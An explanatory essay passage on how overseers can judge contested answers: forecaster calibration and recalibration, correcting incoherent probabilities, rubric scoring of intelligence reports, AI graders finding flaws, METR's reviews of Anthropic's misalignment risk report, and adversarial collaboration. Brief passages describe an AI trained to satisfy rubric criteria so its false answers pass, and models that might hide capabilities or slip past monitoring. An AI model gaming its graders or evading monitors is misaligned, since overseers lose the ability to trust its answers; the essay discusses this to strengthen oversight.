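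A better method can still do worse on a single question, so comparing methods on one question can favor the wrong one. In September 2011, the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill at least one civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as time passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as "yes". Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

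### Too much confidence or too little

Some analysts are underconfident, although analysts' training commonly warns about overconfidence. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made for policymakers between 2005 and 2011. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074 on the 0-to-1 scale. Their main fault was underconfidence. Events that the analysts called likely happened more often than they said, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Underconfidence was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

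The researchers left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous, so the results may slightly overstate the unit's accuracy. Counting those forecasts as partly right or unknown raised the Brier score to 0.090, which is still very good.

Mandel and Barnes then *recalibrated* the forecasts, replacing each stated probability with one that better matched the unit's record. They used the formula

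t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

where f is the original probability, t is the new one, and a controls how far the forecasts move. If a is 1, nothing changes. If it is above 1, every forecast except 50% moves towards 0 or 100%. The best value for this unit was 2.2. A forecast of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and 3 to the power of 2.2 is about 11.2, so the new odds are 11.2 to 1, or 92%.

Recalibration cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. It left the forecasts in the same order, so it didn't help to tell true claims from false ones. By the decomposition of the Brier score, the improvement would lower the unit's score from 0.074 to about 0.060. Mandel and Barnes chose the recalibration parameter, 2.2, using the same forecasts on which they measured the gain, so the benefit for new forecasts might be smaller.

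Newer evidence suggests the opposite. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) gathered more than 60,000 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partner countries. Most of the questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials said a statement was 90% likely to be true, it was true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to every question.

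Friedman also gave a randomly chosen group some information about earlier participants' overconfidence, which took about two minutes to read. The group's average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't see it. Greater caution accounted for 91% of the improvement. Even so, the people who read the information did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question.

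The Canadian forecasts came from finished reports by specialists, who knew that policymakers would read them, whereas the officials in the survey gave quick answers on many topics. Friedman describes the survey results as evidence about intuition. The right correction for one group would have made the other group's judgments less accurate. Mandel and Barnes's adjustment moves a forecast of 90% to about 99%, while Friedman advises officials to treat a 90% judgment as closer to 60%.

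A person can need opposite corrections on similar tasks. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial course. In one exercise, people imagine choosing between a bet that pays $1,000 if their answer is right and a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. Someone who states 80% confidence but prefers the wheel should lower that figure. The course also tells people to imagine that their answer is wrong and explain why.

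In one of the tests, analysts gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Their ranges were too narrow before the course, which showed overconfidence, and much better calibrated afterwards. In the other, they judged which of two cities was larger and stated their confidence. They were underconfident before the course and more so afterwards. Analysts who improved more on one test didn't tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had mainly made people less confident, rather than better at knowing when they were right. The study had no untrained comparison group, but taking the tests a second time wouldn't easily explain why calibration improved on one and got worse on the other.

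The same could happen to people reviewing AI answers. A warning against trusting AI too much might help reviewers who accept too many wrong answers, but it would make reviewers who already reject too many good ones do worse. Without an answer key, it is hard to know which group a reviewer belongs to.

### Correcting incoherent probabilities

Incoherence is easier to find because it shows up in the judgments themselves, and people can learn to avoid some of it. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, taught 43 trainee analysts to turn percentages into counts of cases on a tree diagram. For example, suppose 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do about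 95 of the other 990. A woman who tests positive therefore has an 8/103 chance, or about 8%, of having cancer. In earlier research, 95 out of 100 doctors gave answers roughly ten times too high.

After the lesson, the analysts' probabilities were closer to the values given by Bayes' theorem, and their probabilities for a hypothesis and its opposite came closer to adding up to 1. Mandel had no untrained comparison group and tested the analysts immediately after the lesson, so the study can't show how long the benefit lasted.

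A statistician can also correct people's probabilities afterwards, without asking them to reason differently. The method, sometimes called *coherentization*, finds the coherent set closest to the original. For example, if an analyst gives probabilities of {0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3} to four hypotheses, exactly one of which must be true, the set is incoherent because it sums to 1.2 instead of 1.

1. Add them up. The total is 1.2, which is 0.2 too high.
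2. Divide the excess equally among the four hypotheses, which gives 0.05 each.
3. Subtract that from each probability. The result is {0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.25}, which adds up to 1.
4. Measure how far the probabilities moved by squaring the four changes, adding them and taking the square root: √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.1. This distance measures how incoherent the original set was.

Equal subtraction gives the closest set because squaring penalises one large change more than several small ones with the same total. If equal subtraction would make a probability negative, that probability is set to zero and the rest of the excess is subtracted equally from the others. For example, {0.02, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3} becomes {0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2}.

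This correction can't make the Brier score for the whole set worse, whichever hypothesis is true, even though it sometimes lowers the probability of the true hypothesis. In the first example, the squared gaps add up to 0.58 before the correction and 0.57 after it if the third hypothesis is true. If the first hypothesis is true, they fall from 0.98 to 0.97. In both cases the total falls by 0.01, which is the square of the distance moved.

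Other ways of making probabilities coherent lack this guarantee. Dividing each number by 1.2, which seems just as reasonable, gives roughly {0.17, 0.25, 0.33, 0.25}. If the third hypothesis is true, the squared gaps add up to about 0.60, worse than the original 0.58. This helps explain how a language model could remove every incoherence from a set of forecasts and still make them less accurate, as happened in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues.

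The guarantee also assumes that the list of hypotheses is complete. An analyst whose probabilities add up to 0.8 may have made a mistake, or may suspect that the true explanation isn't on the list. The correction would raise all the listed probabilities and remove any sign of that suspicion. The analyst should add a hypothesis for "something else" before anyone corrects the numbers.

### What correction and averaging achieved

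The researchers who ran the British trial of ACH, in which analysts worked out a captive's tribe, applied this correction to the results. The analysts' four probabilities had added up to far more than 1, and correcting them cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15, a reduction of 35%. Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts cut the error to 0.09, 61% below the original. Dividing each analyst's probabilities by their total would have worked slightly better than the closest-set method on this task, with an error of 0.13 before averaging.

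Most of the benefit of averaging came from small groups. Adding a second or third analyst usually reduced the error, but adding one more after that made no statistically significant difference.

These figures overstate how much the analysts knew. The researchers ran the same procedures on random numbers, which contain no knowledge, and correction cut the error from 0.33 to 0.21, about the same proportion as for the analysts. Averaging then reduced the error further, by about as much as it did for the real judgments.

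Averaging improves random numbers because their errors cancel out. The more sets someone averages, the closer the result gets to 25% for each tribe. On this task, 25% for each tribe has an average error of 0.135 against the benchmark of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, which is better than the typical analyst's 0.15 after correction. The 50 analysts' average had a lower error, 0.09, but its advantage over 25% for each tribe is much smaller than the 61% reduction.

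The order of the tribes is a better sign that the analysts knew something. As the researchers averaged the probabilities of more analysts, the resulting ranking of the tribes came closer to the benchmark's. Averaging random numbers had no such effect. A smaller error alone may only mean that the extremes have cancelled out, so a claim that averaging has improved a group's judgment should include a comparison against random answers or equal probabilities.

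Averaging also can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. If every analyst had ignored the tribes' population shares but otherwise reasoned perfectly, the least likely tribe would still have ranked first in the average of a thousand analysts' judgments.

The researchers hoped to improve on a plain average by giving more weight to analysts whose original probabilities were more coherent. An analyst who answered 50% for all four tribes, for example, would count only 8% as much as a perfectly coherent one. This had worked in earlier studies of general knowledge, but here it did slightly worse than equal weights, possibly because coherent people in the earlier studies also knew more facts, whereas everyone in the trial had the same information. Coherence may therefore help identify whom to trust on some questions but not on others.

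### Which methods need an answer key

Feedback, recalibration and choosing the best forecasters all require known answers. Forecasters can't learn their Brier scores until the events resolve. Mandel and Barnes needed outcomes to find that the Canadian unit was underconfident and by how much, and the Good Judgment Project needed a year of results to identify its top 2%. An organisation could score people on answerable questions and apply the results to contested ones, but the corrections might not transfer. Kelly and Mandel's analysts needed opposite corrections on two tests that were both about city populations.

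Teaching people to use comparison classes doesn't require knowing the answer to the question at hand. But the evidence that the training works comes from forecasts that researchers could score within months, and many conceptual questions have no obvious comparison class.

Coherence correction and plain averaging need only the judgments, so an overseer can use them on a contested question if people can express their views as probabilities. Friedman's survey suggests a simple way to apply them. In one part, half of the participants estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%, which showed that people leaned towards whichever statement they were given.

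An overseer could likewise ask some reviewers how likely an AI's answer is to be right, and others how likely it is to be wrong. If the averages are 70% and 50%, the closest coherent pair is 60% and 40%. Using that pair removes the reviewers' tendency to agree with the question, but they could still all have missed the same flaw in the AI's argument.

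## Scoring the reasoning instead of the answer

An overseer can also examine the argument behind an AI's answer, usually by scoring it with a *rubric*, a list of criteria with a scale for each. Raters don't need an answer key, so they can score arguments on any contested question. But a high score is evidence for the answer only if well-argued answers are true more often than poorly argued ones, and hardly anyone has tested that.

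### Nine standards for an intelligence report

The 2004 law that required US intelligence agencies to use alternative analysis also called for an ombudsman to check the quality of their reports. An office under the Director of National Intelligence does this by rating samples of reports against the standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203. According to the directive's 2015 version, a good report should:

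1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods
2. express and explain the uncertainty in its main judgments
3. separate the underlying information from the analysts' assumptions and judgments
4. analyse alternatives
5. show its relevance to the reader and address the implications
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain whether its judgments have changed since earlier reports
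8. make accurate judgments
9. use visual information effectively, where appropriate

Only the eighth standard is about truth, and raters usually can't know whether a report meets it. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, tested a simplified version of the office's rating scale, on which raters marked the accuracy of judgments as "unclear" (0 points), "conditioned" (2 points) or "unconditioned" (3 points). These labels describe how definitely an analyst stated a judgment, so a wrong judgment could apparently get full marks if it was stated definitely.

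### Whether raters agree

Some critics had dismissed the standards as common sense. If they were, people should be able to apply them consistently without training. Marcoci and colleagues gave 41 postgraduate students 27 reports on six reasoning problems. Three students rated each report on eight of the standards, leaving out the one about earlier reports.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the raters. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, but the value for the combined scores of three raters was only 0.29.

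In a second experiment, 36 other students first worked in groups of two or three for 45 minutes to agree on scores for a practice report. They then rated new reports individually, and the intraclass correlation for three raters was 0.61. The correlation between their scores and those of experts who knew the problems well also rose from 0.29 to 0.61. Marcoci and colleagues call this cautiously good news for the standards.

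The experiments were small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.61 ran from −0.10 to 0.89. The second experiment used the 13 reports on which raters had agreed least in the first, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat without any training. The members of each practice group also went on to rate the same report, while other groups rated other reports. If one group had become lenient while practicing together, its report would have received three high scores, which would have counted as agreement that the report was good. Splitting up the practice groups would have tested whether the students had learned to apply the standards or only to agree with one another.

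Training made almost no difference to the reliability of a single rater, which remained low, so the researchers advise against leaving an assessment to one person. Even trained raters disagreed substantially about how well a report described its sources, whether its judgments were accurate and whether its logic was clear. Most of the improvement was on other standards, such as discussing alternatives and using visual information.

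The scoring formula also affected agreement. When the researchers gave evidence and reasoning more weight than communication, agreement among three raters was zero without training and 0.49 with it.

### Better scores from better techniques

Reviewers can also use the standards to judge an analytic technique. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) did this in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a pilot study at the policy research organisation RAND. They read 63 finished reports from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. Eighteen showed some use of a structured technique, most often a set of alternative scenarios. The reviewers thought these reports covered a wider range of outcomes than the others. They also thought the arguments in these reports tended to be more logical, with assumptions better separated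 from judgments.

Part of this result is almost automatic, because a report built around alternative scenarios is bound to do well on the standard about alternatives. Analysts also chose when to use a technique, so the better reports may have come from analysts who had more time or a more suitable topic. The reviewers had only what the reports disclosed, so they couldn't always tell whether an analyst had used a technique without mentioning it.

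Artner and colleagues didn't examine accuracy, and they warn against applying their findings to intelligence reports in general. They suggest a future study could choose factual questions that the agencies couldn't answer at the time but could later, such as the properties of a secret weapon that a country went on to use in battle.

An experiment funded by IARPA compared techniques more directly, using online workers in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree. Some worked on case problems unaided, some used a technique with a fixed order of steps, and others used TRACE, a more flexible tool with no set order. Raters scored the participants' reasoning with a codebook and a key for each case. TRACE users' reasoning scored higher than either other group's. However, a technical fault let some people in a comparison group add comments to the source documents, which affected 36 cases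 on one problem and four on another.

The experiment suggests that a flexible tool helps people write better arguments, but higher reasoning scores don't establish that more of them reached the right conclusion. Heuer, who devised ACH, argued in a 2009 lecture that quality of analysis is a better test of such techniques than accuracy, partly because it is hard to call a probability right or wrong. That is true of a single forecast, but researchers can score large numbers of forecasts together, as they did in the forecasting tournament.

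### From a good score to a true answer

An overseer who accepts an AI's answer because its reasoning scored well is relying on three premises:

1. Other raters would give it a similar score.
2. The score reflects the quality of the reasoning.
3. On questions of this kind, better reasoning leads to true answers more often.

These closely match the assumptions that Marcoci and colleagues identify behind Directive 203. They ran experiments on how much raters agreed with each other and with experts, and left the link between reasoning and accuracy for a later study.

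The evidence linking good reasoning to accuracy is mixed. The historian Richard Immerman has written that a small set of studies found a correlation between outstanding analytic work and accuracy, but Marcoci and colleagues had no access to those studies. In the forecasting tournament, forecasts that used comparison classes were more accurate. In the British trial, people who used analysis of competing hypotheses were better at rating the evidence but no more accurate. A rubric that rewarded careful rating of evidence would still have given them higher scores.

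Even if every premise holds on average, the score may be weak evidence of accuracy. The trained students' scores correlated at 0.61 with the experts' ratings. If those ratings correlated at 0.5 with accuracy, and the students' scores contained no other information about accuracy, the students' scores would correlate with accuracy at 0.61 × 0.5, or about 0.31.

The correlation between the students' scores and accuracy could also be zero or negative. If A is positively correlated with B, and B with C, then A and C are certain to be positively correlated only when the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1. Since 0.61² is about 0.37, the correlation between expert ratings and accuracy would have to exceed √0.63, or about 0.79, to guarantee that higher-scoring reports tended to be more accurate. Below that, the students might, for example, have given extra credit for a confident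 tone that was more common in wrong answers.

Rewarding form is a particular problem when an AI writes the answers, because developers can train it to score well. Suppose an AI is right 60% of the time, and 80% of its true answers pass a rubric, as do 60% of its false ones. Of every 100 answers, 48 true ones and 24 false ones pass, so a passing answer is true 67% of the time, only slightly more often than the AI's answers overall. If training then teaches the AI to include whatever the raters look for, its false answers may pass as often as its true ones, and passing would no longer help identify which answers are true.

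Raters can also share the author's blind spots, either because they hold the same mistaken assumption or because they see only what the author chose to include. Before the invasion of Iraq, the only US intelligence official who had met the informant Curveball warned the CIA about his credibility. A CIA official replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said. Someone rating a finished report for its logic could not have learned about that exchange unless the report mentioned it.

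An AI that grades another AI's answers may have learned from much of the same text and picked up the same errors. The overlap is greatest when a model reviews work about itself. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the dangers of the company's own models and includes Claude's review of that assessment. Claude may find real mistakes, but its approval adds less assurance than an outsider's would, because one of the questions is whether Claude can be trusted.

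### Rejecting an answer and finding its flaw

A grader can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, perhaps by rejecting a bad argument over a harmless sentence and missing the real mistake. Counting correct verdicts won't reveal this, so *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) measures verdicts and explanations separately. The researchers collected long answers to difficult questions in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts had marked what was wrong with the flawed ones. AI models from 2024 and 2025 judged whether each answer was correct, then tried to explain any error. Another model compared their explanations with the experts'.

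Models that were equally good at reaching a verdict sometimes differed in how well they explained it. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at finding the error.

The hardest test used arguments about whether computer programs were correct. Some arguments reached the wrong verdict, and others reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning.

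| Type of flawed argument | Best model found the flaw | Human experts found the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict about the program | 77% | 60% |
| Right verdict, faulty reasons | 40% | 26% |

A likely explanation is that a grader who can work out whether the program runs correctly will notice a wrong verdict and look for the mistake in the argument. A correct verdict doesn't prompt that search. Recchia and colleagues report that both models and people often missed subtle errors in arguments with a correct conclusion.

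On a contested question, graders can't check the conclusion, so they may do no better than the 40% and 26% in the second row. They may do even worse when they agree with the conclusion, because of confirmation bias. However, the study didn't test contested questions, and newer models may find more flaws. Some apparent failures may also be differences of opinion. A grader got credit only for matching one expert's account of what was wrong, and the experts often disagreed.

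On the science questions, OpenAI's o3 model correctly identified the first error in 69% of flawed solutions, and in 79% when the researchers also gave it the correct solution. The confidence intervals overlap, so the true benefit of having the correct solution could be smaller or larger than 10 percentage points. Even with it, the model disagreed with the experts about the first error in about a fifth of cases.

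An overseer who uses an AI grader should ask it to name the most important flaw, because a score or rejection alone gives the overseer nothing to check. The overseer should then check whether correcting that flaw would change the conclusion. Researchers can also plant errors in otherwise sound answers and measure how often a grader finds them.

### A sound conclusion with a weak argument

Reviewers of an AI safety argument have faced the opposite situation, believing the conclusion but not most of the argument for it. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through *misalignment*, which means having aims or tendencies that their developers didn't intend. The argument's eight claims included that the models were unlikely to have strong capabilities they could use covertly, that severe, widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone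 unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

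Their position is consistent because strength in one claim can partly make up for weakness in another. A model incapable of causing a catastrophe poses little risk of one, whatever its aims, so the conclusion can be true even if the case for the model's good intentions is weak.

Anthropic's report would have passed if METR had given only a verdict, but it might well have failed if METR had given only a score for reasoning, and readers might then have wrongly inferred that the danger was high. Neither result would have shown readers what the conclusion depended on. Readers need to know this because a risk that is low due to limited capabilities may rise as models improve, so someone needs to reassess it with each new model.

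METR's agreement is also fairly weak evidence that the risk really was low. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The internal version did include examples withheld from the public, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone scoring only the public report would probably have rated that part of the argument too highly.

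In November, METR published another review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risks of using AI to automate AI research. METR had much more access this time, including extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

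## Adversarial collaboration: how it works and what it changes

A reviewer who already accepts a conclusion is less likely to notice flaws in the argument for it. In an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers with opposing views design a study together and agree on predictions and tests before they see any results. Each side has an opponent who has a strong motive to find its mistakes and can object while there is still time to change the study.

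### From published quarrels to a joint procedure

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did much to promote the method. In a lecture called *Adversarial Collaboration*, he traces it to a disagreement about forty years earlier with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They were studying a visual effect together and had different theories about the role of attention. Kahneman would design an experiment and get Treisman to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would find a plausible reason within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when her tests of his theory went against him. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people seemed to become that much cleverer when they had an unwelcome result to explain.

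Kahneman thinks this happens because people normally reason forward, from a theory to its predictions. To see how the theory could survive an unwelcome result, they would have to think of an extra assumption, which is hard if the test is a good one. So they provisionally concede that the result would count against them. Once they know the result, they can work backward from it to a slightly modified theory, which is much easier. They sincerely believe their only mistake was failing to see that the experiment proved nothing.

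Scientists usually conduct such disputes in print, with a critique, a reply and a rejoinder. Kahneman called this "angry science" and complained that critics attack the weakest argument in a caricature of their opponent's position, and that hardly anyone concedes anything. He suggested that opponents do research together instead. He didn't know that other psychologists had already tried this in a 1988 study of goal setting.

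One of Kahneman's early collaborations was about regret. He believed that people regret their actions more than their failures to act, but Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec had found that old people spend more time regretting things they didn't do. Kahneman answered that this kind of regret is wistful and not very intense. When they tested the idea together, they found that the regret was mostly wistful but could also be intense, so neither side had been entirely right.

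His next collaboration, with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig, was sometimes unpleasant because both men wanted to win and didn't fully trust each other. They chose Barbara Mellers as an arbiter, and their experience led to a protocol published in 2001. It made the arbiter responsible for keeping records, required both sides to accept in advance that the first study would be inconclusive, and allowed each to propose another experiment afterwards. If the losing side came up with a new explanation for the result, the next experiment could test it.

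Researchers have since added *preregistration*, which means publishing the predictions and the plan for analysing the data before doing the study. A full version of the procedure now has these steps, although not every project uses all of them:

| Step | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Each side writes down what it expects to find | Claiming afterwards to have expected whatever happened |
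| Both sides agree on what to measure and how | Choosing methods that favour one's own theory |
| They agree on what each possible result would mean | Explaining away an unwelcome result |
| An arbiter trusted by both sides settles disputes and keeps records | Arguing later about what the two sides agreed |
| They preregister the plan | Trying many analyses and reporting the one that gives the desired answer |
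| Neutral researchers collect or analyse the data | Letting hopes influence the measurements |
| They publish together, whatever the result | Burying unwelcome findings or caricaturing the other side |

Kahneman was particularly concerned that theorists choose experiments they expect to support their view, without fully realising it. An opponent will push for experiments likely to embarrass them. Both sides made wrong predictions in all three of the experimental collaborations he joined. This disappointed him at first, but he came to see it as a good outcome because each project exposed weaknesses in both theories.

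### What participants report

Hardly anyone had studied how adversarial collaborations turn out before Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025). For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, they contacted 87 people who had worked on 18 of these projects, and 29 people from 13 projects filled out a survey or gave an interview. Most respondents had found the work harder than an ordinary project, often because the two sides took a long time to agree on methods. Most also thought the research was better than their other work, and nobody thought it was worse. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, nine of them only in particular circumstances.

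The survey also asked whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% of respondents said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave a mixed or complicated answer. The 34% probably overstates how many people changed their own minds, because a respondent could say yes if only their opponent had shifted. Respondents who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that their opponent had moved towards them. Five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough, and none said the results had favoured the opponent.

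There are several possible reasons for this. People whose theories did badly may have been less willing to answer the survey, or may have interpreted the results too favorably. The results may also have been mixed. An arbiter of several collaborations reported never having seen anyone change their mind entirely, but added that the evidence hadn't yet justified such a change, because both sides had usually been exaggerating. The survey can't show which explanation matters most.

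Everyone who replied had completed a project or was close to completing one. The most common answer about conflict was that there had been none, but people whose collaborations had collapsed would presumably have answered differently. Isch and colleagues also relied on what participants told them, and didn't measure anyone's beliefs before and after or have outsiders assess the quality of the research.

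They didn't measure calibration either, and neither did the researchers in the three collaborations described below. The claim that adversarial collaboration improves calibration therefore lacks the kind of evidence that exists for an hour of forecasting training. To test it directly, researchers could randomly assign colleagues to work with opponents or allies, ask both groups for probabilities about the results of many future studies, and compare their Brier scores. This would be difficult because such collaborations are rare and each answers only a few questions.

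The arbiters could see what each team would have done without an opponent, and thought the teams would often have made different choices and reached confident, contradictory conclusions. With opponents involved, they saw the teams choose their methods more carefully and draw more restrained conclusions. This would improve the teams' calibration only if they had been overconfident to begin with.

### Choosing one measure out of forty-four

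Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals. Some believe conservatism stems partly from inflexible thinking and a need for certainty. Others believe every political group resists unwelcome information to about the same degree. There is also evidence that people at both political extremes are more rigid than moderates, which could be true under either view.

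Researchers didn't agree on what rigidity meant, which was part of the problem. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 25 definitions and 23 ways of measuring it. Some questionnaires also mixed rigidity with political opinion, so people could score as more rigid because of what they believed, regardless of how they had come to believe it.

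The team included researchers who had published work supporting each view. They listed 44 measures of rigidity, and each researcher independently rated every measure for quality and political bias. They then met and discarded any that even one of them considered flawed, biased or not really about rigidity. The only measure left was how much people change their beliefs in response to evidence.

They chose the test materials in a similar way, using a trial with 2,012 people to look for matched pairs of political statements that appealed to opposite sides, and for sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally. One pair consisted of the claims that Republicans are less tolerant than Democrats of other ethnic groups and that Democrats are less tolerant than Republicans of opposing political attitudes. Participants in the main studies saw one statement from each pair, rated its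 accuracy from 0 to 100, read evidence for it attributed to a source such as a university, and rated it again. A moderator ran the analyses. This person had not led any published work supporting any of the three views and had no part in the design.

The two main studies had 6,181 American participants. In the first, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points towards the evidence and conservatives moved 17.7. In the second, which included more people from the political extremes, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives moved 12.8. In the combined data, people who rated themselves one *standard deviation* (a measure of the typical spread within a group) more conservative moved about 0.6 to 1.0 points less, on a scale from −100 to 100. People who were one standard deviation more extreme moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less. People's views on specific political issues, unlike the labels they gave themselves,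 had no significant relationship with how much they moved.

The researchers agreed on these numbers but could still interpret them differently. Those who thought conservatives were more rigid could point to a difference that appeared in both studies and never significantly reversed, while those who thought the groups were alike could say it was close to zero. The team had deliberately not decided in advance how big a difference would need to be to matter, partly because any threshold seemed arbitrary. They had therefore skipped the step of agreeing on what each result would mean, so they still disagreed about that after the studies.

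But the disagreement was now much smaller. Both sides accepted that the difference was tiny on this measure, and they recommended studying when and where politics predicts rigidity instead of asking which political side is more rigid.

If every researcher has a veto, one side can reject a sound measure because it tends to produce embarrassing results, and the measure that survives may cover only part of the original question. Bowes and colleagues say that other definitions of rigidity would almost certainly give different results. Changing one's mind more isn't always a sign of better reasoning, since a well-informed person may have good reason to doubt a claim in a short summary of research.

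### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate consortium, a group of neuroscientists, applied the method to the harder question of how the brain produces conscious experience, testing two prominent theories. *Integrated information theory*, first proposed by Giulio Tononi in 2004, identifies consciousness with the information a system has as a whole, beyond the information in its parts. Its supporters expect the brain network responsible to lie mainly at the back of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network. The broadcast begins with a burst of activity called ignition, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays an especially important part.

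Leading proponents of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory worked with neutral researchers on the design. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

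The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which stayed on a screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers measured blood flow in the brains of 120 people and magnetic fields produced by brain activity in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. At least two laboratories used each method. The theories' proponents took no part in collecting or analysing the data. For the blood-flow and magnetic-field measurements, the researchers refined their analysis on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest.

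| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person is seeing? | At the back of the cortex, with nothing to gain by adding prefrontal data | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Both areas revealed whether it was a face or an object, and prefrontal data added nothing. Only the back reliably revealed which way a face was turned. |
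| What happens while an image stays in view? | Activity at the back continues for as long as the image is there | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back did continue. The prefrontal cortex responded when the image appeared but not when it disappeared. |
| Which areas synchronise their activity? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image is there | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | The measure agreed in advance supported neither prediction. |

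The most serious result for the workspace theory was the lack of ignition when the image disappeared. The theory implied that the workspace should register this clear change in what participants could see, but in the planned analysis, none of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted pattern. Poor sensitivity probably doesn't explain this, because 123 of those electrodes detected a response when an image appeared, and electrodes in visual areas detected responses when it disappeared.

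Integrated information theory's main failure was the lack of sustained synchrony at the back of the cortex, since the theory holds that a network's activity and connections determine what a person experiences. This evidence is weaker because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas the test required. The theory passed the test on lasting activity, but the standard was lenient, as only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked how long the image was visible. The brain recordings also showed no lasting trace of which way a face was turned, although participants could see this the whole time.

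After the agreed measure of synchrony supported neither side, the researchers tried another. The result fit the workspace theory better, but it is weaker evidence because the two sides hadn't agreed on that measure in advance.

Tononi and Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of the workspace theory, both signed the paper reporting these failures, but they didn't have to agree on what the failures meant. The neutral researchers wrote the main discussion, in which they gave no overall verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Each camp added its own interpretation separately. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that supporters of the workspace theory have also published their own reading of the data. Isch and colleagues, whose survey came out weeks after the *Nature* paper, knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat.

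Both camps could keep their central ideas because the experiment tested those ideas only indirectly, through claims about which parts of the brain are involved and when. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could revise those claims and leave the mathematical or computational core of their theory unchanged.

This also helps explain why the experiment didn't calm a public quarrel. In 2023, the philosopher David Chalmers and the neuroscientist Christof Koch settled a 1998 bet about consciousness, and integrated information theory received a lot of publicity. That September, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling the theory "pseudoscience". According to Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023), even some of the theory's critics objected to the letter, and one response called it "so bad". The Conversation's *Nobody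 knows how consciousness works* warned that the dispute could do lasting damage to the field.

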